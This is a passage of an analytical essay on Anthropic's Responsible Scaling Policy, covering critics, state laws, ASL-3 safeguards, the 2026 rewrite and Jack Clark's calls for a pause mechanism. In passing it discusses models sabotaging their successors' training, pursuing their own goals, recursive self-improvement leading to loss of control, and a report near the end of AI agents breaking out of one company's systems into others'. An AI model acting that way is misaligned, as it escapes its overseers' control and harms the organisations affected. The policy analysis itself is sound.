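Accepting mandatory disclosure is a real concession about information, but Anthropic still sets the thresholds. When the company revised the policy in October 2024, a writer who posted a reaction with *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the procedure for major decisions was little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding. The writer wanted strong third-party auditing and doubted that the policy would be sufficient if other companies adopted it. That doubt matters for Clark's larger case, because a model for the industry has to work at companies whose leaders worry less than Anthropic's do.

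### Whether voluntary policies delay laws

Campos expected companies to promote weak versions of these policies to governments, arguing that a pause was unrealistic and would hurt innovation. He thought lawmakers would struggle to tell weak versions from strong ones, because they differ in details that nobody had quantified. Lawmakers would probably choose a weak version, since it appears to offer safety with no downside. He wanted every such policy to carry a notice that it was not a recommendation for regulation, which is the opposite of presenting it as a prototype. A commenter under the launch announcement likewise thought self-regulation could affect hard law "either by preventing it, or by creating a template".

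Christiano's defense depended on his belief that voluntary policies made effective regulation more likely, because they show governments what companies already do and help establish that serious precautions may be necessary. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had believed the reverse. He admitted that he was no expert on this, and that his impression came from people who knew more about policy and from settings where the likely alternative to a voluntary policy was to do even less.

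Hubinger, who disclosed that he works at Anthropic, described how voluntary promises might become law. Companies commit first, while the strictest conditions are still in the future and place no burden on them. Governments then see that most of the industry has accepted a standard while a few developers are "charging ahead recklessly", a problem they know how to solve. The first step convincingly explains why companies sign, but it is also a reason to worry, because their promises get harder to keep as the strictest conditions approach.

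A commenter under Campos's post agreed that existing policies were insufficient, but expected AI's growing economic importance to give governments many chances to improve on an early law. Campos thought dangerous systems would arrive before governments could revise it. Which view is right probably depends on how fast AI progresses.

Clark answers the delay objection by calling for legislation. Anthropic had done so since October 2024, and in 2025 it opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which it called "too blunt". By October 2026 the critics' fear had partly come true. The Trump administration was calling for the industry to police itself, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). Nothing suggests that the RSP had persuaded the administration to take that position.

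At an event in Bangkok during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, Clark criticized how little regulation AI faces. Российская газета's *Соучредитель Anthropic Кларк* (2026) reported that he was struck that the toys he buys for his children face more regulation than the technology he works on, and that he compared the situation to driving a Formula 1 car at night with no brakes or crash barriers. His criticism suggests that he does not see voluntary policies as a way to avoid regulation.

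So Clark can't fairly be accused of offering self-regulation as a substitute for law. But his support for a law doesn't make the policy enforceable in the meantime. Anthropic was training and selling more capable models throughout these years, and the more urgently Clark says that a voluntary system isn't enough, the less his audience can rely on his own company's.

### The charge that Anthropic profits from fear

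David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the opposite criticism. On 13 October 2025 Clark shared an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Axios's *New AI battle* reported that he argued too many people were pretending AI couldn't threaten humanity, and that society had to admit the danger before it could "tame it and live together". He called AI a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), and wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where it was heading.

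Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also reported his claim that the company was mostly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. He was accusing Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to win rules that it can afford to follow but smaller companies can't.

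Clark's immediate response was mild. The Decoder reported that he called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had "a slightly different view" in some. This addressed political loyalty but left the accusation unanswered. Amodei issued a longer statement in favor of a national standard. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that he rebutted the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's views. The quarrel was still going in August 2026. By then Sacks was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

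Clark made a better case on Odd Lots, when Weisenthal asked whether partisanship explained the company's trouble with the administration. He wouldn't speculate about motives, but said that AI systems "create their own evidence". Talking about AI's potential for cyberattacks or biological weapons had seemed odd years earlier, but now the cyber abilities had arrived, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a letter calling for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. He also argued that the technology industry had told only optimistic stories about social media, and that this hadn't worked.

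That is a good answer to the charge of "fear-mongering", because a warning that comes true wasn't invented to frighten people. It is a weaker answer to "regulatory capture", since anyone who suspects large companies of wanting rules that keep out small ones won't be surprised that three of them signed the same letter. Clark's most useful evidence against that charge is his earlier opposition, in June 2024, to development licenses and new approval agencies, the kinds of rules most likely to protect an established company.

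Anthropic may have been trying to capture its regulators, but if so, it had had little success by the summer of 2026. On the day Clark recorded Odd Lots, the company was in daily talks with the government about its newest model, and nobody could say when Americans would be able to use it. Nick Gillespie of the libertarian magazine Reason, who interviewed Clark that month, spoke of a "government clampdown on Anthropic".

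Some safety advocates also accuse Anthropic of capture, for nearly the opposite reason. A commenter under Christiano's post complained that the company had invented its own framework, ignored more thorough ones, and would now lobby governments to enforce its own, giving people a feeling of safety while development went on. This critic fears that the rules will be too light for Anthropic, which could be true of the same law that Sacks fears would be too heavy for startups. If the law required companies to write and publish a policy but set no minimum standard of safety, it would require little extra work from Anthropic, which has been writing one since 2023, but would still burden a small company with no compliance staff. That would be true even if Clark is sincere, and there is no particular reason to doubt that he is.

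## Whether companies copied it, laws followed and Anthropic kept it

Other companies copied the RSP, at least in their written policies. GovAI counted 11 that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and wrote that many had modeled theirs on Anthropic's. Their reasons for doing so are less clear.

The early adopters fit Clark's account best. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. But governments were already pushing by then. Britain had asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below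 those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the ten days before it opened.

For those later companies, a deadline set by governments probably mattered more than Anthropic's commercial success. Still, the Seoul pledge has the RSP's if-then structure, so Anthropic can claim much of the credit for the template, along with ARC Evals (now METR), which pitched the idea to developers with Holden Karnofsky's help before he joined Anthropic. There is little sign that customers drove any of this, although the race-to-the-top argument predicts they would. Karnofsky has moved away from the idea that companies compete over the wording of their policies, and now puts more hope in one company adopting a good practice and the others matching it.

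### From policy to statute

Lawmakers adopted one part of the RSP almost directly, the duty to have and publish such a policy. Anthropic had published its own voluntarily in 2023 and in October 2024 asked legislators to make this a requirement. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has required large frontier developers to have and publish such policies since January 2026. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

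SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, whereas before 2026 a company that ignored its own policy risked embarrassment. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so the objection that Anthropic can comply by changing the rules also applies to the law.

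Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before it became law. Clark wrote on X that the company had long preferred a federal standard, but that without one the bill was a solid blueprint for governing AI. The post is one of the few places where he personally backed a law modeled on the RSP, and it goes further than his written answers to Congress the same month.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*, it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* in July 2026, it is the first state law to require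 large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

That is decent evidence for the "prototype" claim. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Karnofsky agrees that much of the most promising legislation consists of requiring companies to have a policy like the RSP. He adds that, in his experience, lawmakers much prefer to require what companies already do, and that no law has come close to demanding specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. The EU may be a partial exception, because its code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to proceed only if a model's systemic risks are acceptable, though the company makes the initial judgment.

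The American laws are also a weaker check on the RSP than they look. A $1 million fine is about a millionth of Anthropic's value in June 2026, which Fortune (2026) put at almost $1 trillion. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, in effect since 8 July, still calls the RSP voluntary and says the company will use other documents to handle legal requirements that differ from it. So a promise that appears only in the RSP is probably no easier to enforce than it was in 2023.

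Congress has passed nothing comparable, though Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline ran out in spring 2026. President Trump then issued an executive order that did not make government safety testing mandatory. Anthropic welcomed the order despite its own calls for regulation, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark calls for ability to slow down AI progression* (2026).

### The safeguards of May 2025

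After the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed some small lapses in following it. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed its autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that version 1.0 had called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created no more than minimal risk. It also loosened several of the requirements it had missed, for instance by allowing six months between tests instead of three.

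The policy's first demanding test came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous, but Karnofsky explains that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of someone using it to make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. An if-then commitment relies on tests giving a fairly clear answer. When they didn't, Anthropic took the cautious reading, as the policy was meant to ensure.

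The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan questions and answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around safeguards, without something like the RSP. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common target. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

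The change Ryan Greenblatt criticized, made a week earlier, concerned theft by insiders. The ASL-3 standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it some months before the deadline.

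### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The old text had implied that the company would stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. Version 3.4 keeps this division:

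| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to make new types of such weapons | Extend protections of that strength to more uses; advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
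| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Publish its abilities, its tendencies and how staff monitor it | Make a strong argument that it won't carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment systematically, get outside review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users nor insiders, including the chief executive, can use it to cause a catastrophe, and that it is unlikely to cause one itself |

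The right-hand column is close to what people had taken the RSP to promise. GovAI points out that the earlier promise was already conditional. A footnote in version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 1.0 had only a narrow emergency clause about a reckless bad actor, so Karnofsky's claim that Anthropic had always warned about other developers fits the policy much better after October 2024 than before. Under version 2.0, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others didn't match them, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

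Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this "has not yet arisen".

Karnofsky's defense goes further. He thinks the old policy was also making Anthropic less honest with itself. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to protect its models against theft by state-backed programs. He saw no way to do this within about two years without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed the threshold. He also thinks that in the current political climate, pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He would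 rather set ambitious but achievable goals.

The timing supports his account of the incentives, though it is unflattering to the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had reached it, the company would have had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of the policy and kept only a higher one.

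Anthropic had also promised in the Seoul pledge, with 15 other companies, not to develop or deploy models whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. A recommendation that Anthropic may decline to follow seems a weak way to keep that promise.

### Risk Reports and the terms on competitors

Anthropic replaced the pause pledge with a promise of more disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, it must assess the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If they justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic also sets public goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap,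 which it describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the Trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. It sees a nearly complete report and publishes its own assessment, which can criticize the company, but it can't stop a release.

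The terms on competitors keep a small part of the old pledge. If Anthropic has a model past the research-automation threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must match their overall standard, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but needn't delay. Anthropic will seldom have the evidence about rivals' unreleased models or private precautions that the first two terms require. The third, which makes the race to the top a rule, is the most likely to apply.

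GovAI's researchers disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep, and they valued the reports on internal models, which no other leading company published in a structured way. They also noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place. But they worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to loosen their own policies without disclosing more. They added that because Anthropic blamed a collective action problem, it should, by its own logic, have been pushing harder for regulation.

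Clark does not appear to have commented publicly on the rewrite.

### The research-automation threshold

The last row of the table is the most serious, because AI that speeds up its own development could bring on the other dangers quickly. In an amended S-1 securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Version 3.4 allows this, because the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the fastest rate it had sustained without much help from AI, if automated research is a plausible cause, and if the trend seems likely to speed up further.

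Anthropic has reworded this test twice since February, but the test is based on the highest research threshold in the old policy. Karnofsky said people generally understood that threshold to require protection against state-backed thieves. He had written in February that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years. Under the old policy, crossing this one would probably have forced Anthropic to show that it had that level of security, pause, or invoke its escape clause. Version 3.4 mainly calls for the security projects, logging and testing listed in the table, unless the terms on competitors apply.

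Karnofsky had expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty had less severe consequences, and the November statement fits that expectation. It is less clear whether the statement makes outside review compulsory. Review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a particular model is past the threshold, and a finding based on future models may not cover any model already in use.

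Outside review worked in that an independent body examined the company's account and publicly corrected it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of material they can't see. That is better than relying on Anthropic's word alone, but it falls short of the verifiable policies that Anthropic asked lawmakers to require in 2024.

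### Clark's call for a brake

Clark set out his own position on pausing in *When AI builds itself*, an essay he wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro for the Anthropic Institute, published on 4 June 2026. They described how much of Anthropic's research Claude was already doing. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans had still chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

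Clark and Favaro thought this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Small faults in today's models might then grow with each generation until people lost control. They thought the world would be better off if it could slow or temporarily stop frontier development. They were asking for the means to pause, which don't exist yet. Fortune overstated their position when it reported that they were urging an industrywide pause.

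Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Clark and Favaro cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that countries can verify such agreements, but noted that this kind of trust took decades to build and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. The 2023 RSP settled all three, but it left the decision to Anthropic.

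They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They wrote that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" because it would put a different company in front without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. The essay never mentions the RSP, but this is the reasoning behind version 3.0, and Karnofsky was among those who gave feedback on the draft. Of the writing with Clark's name on it, the essay comes closest to defending the rewrite. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi reported that in September Clark called slowing down a "collective action problem" on NPR, a phrase that also appears in the policy's introduction.

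GovAI disagreed that a lone pause would achieve so little, arguing that it would credibly signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously and could have pushed others to solve the collective problem. A Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable and then justified going ahead would not have the same effect. Karnofsky grants that a pause could work this way in some circumstances, but doesn't think anyone can define those circumstances reliably enough in advance to promise to pause. The two sides disagree mostly about how governments and rivals would react, which nobody has tested.

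Clark repeated this message to the BBC that week, in the Newsnight interview where he said that the industry had no brake pedal and that he wanted rules to make its leaders' personalities matter less. He also said he was worried for his children if society didn't have a serious conversation about where AI was heading. By September he had a more specific rule in mind. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*, reported that the BBC's Faisal Islam asked him whether Anthropic could pull the plug on its systems. Clark said it could, as most labs could, then asked whether the law should require a kill switch and whether a third party should be able to verify it. He said that over the summer AI agents had broken out of one company's systems and into others'.

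In one sense this extends Clark's 2023 statement to the Security Council that governments could not leave AI to private companies. It also moves him toward heavier rules than he favored in June 2024, when the one idea he was still confident about was that governments should measure AI systems. Requiring a kill switch that outsiders must verify is much lighter than requiring a license, but it would still constrain how companies build and run their systems.

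It is, however, an admission that the RSP has a limit. In 2023 Anthropic presented the policy as a brake it would apply to itself when its safeguards fell behind, but three years later Clark told the BBC that the industry had no brake.
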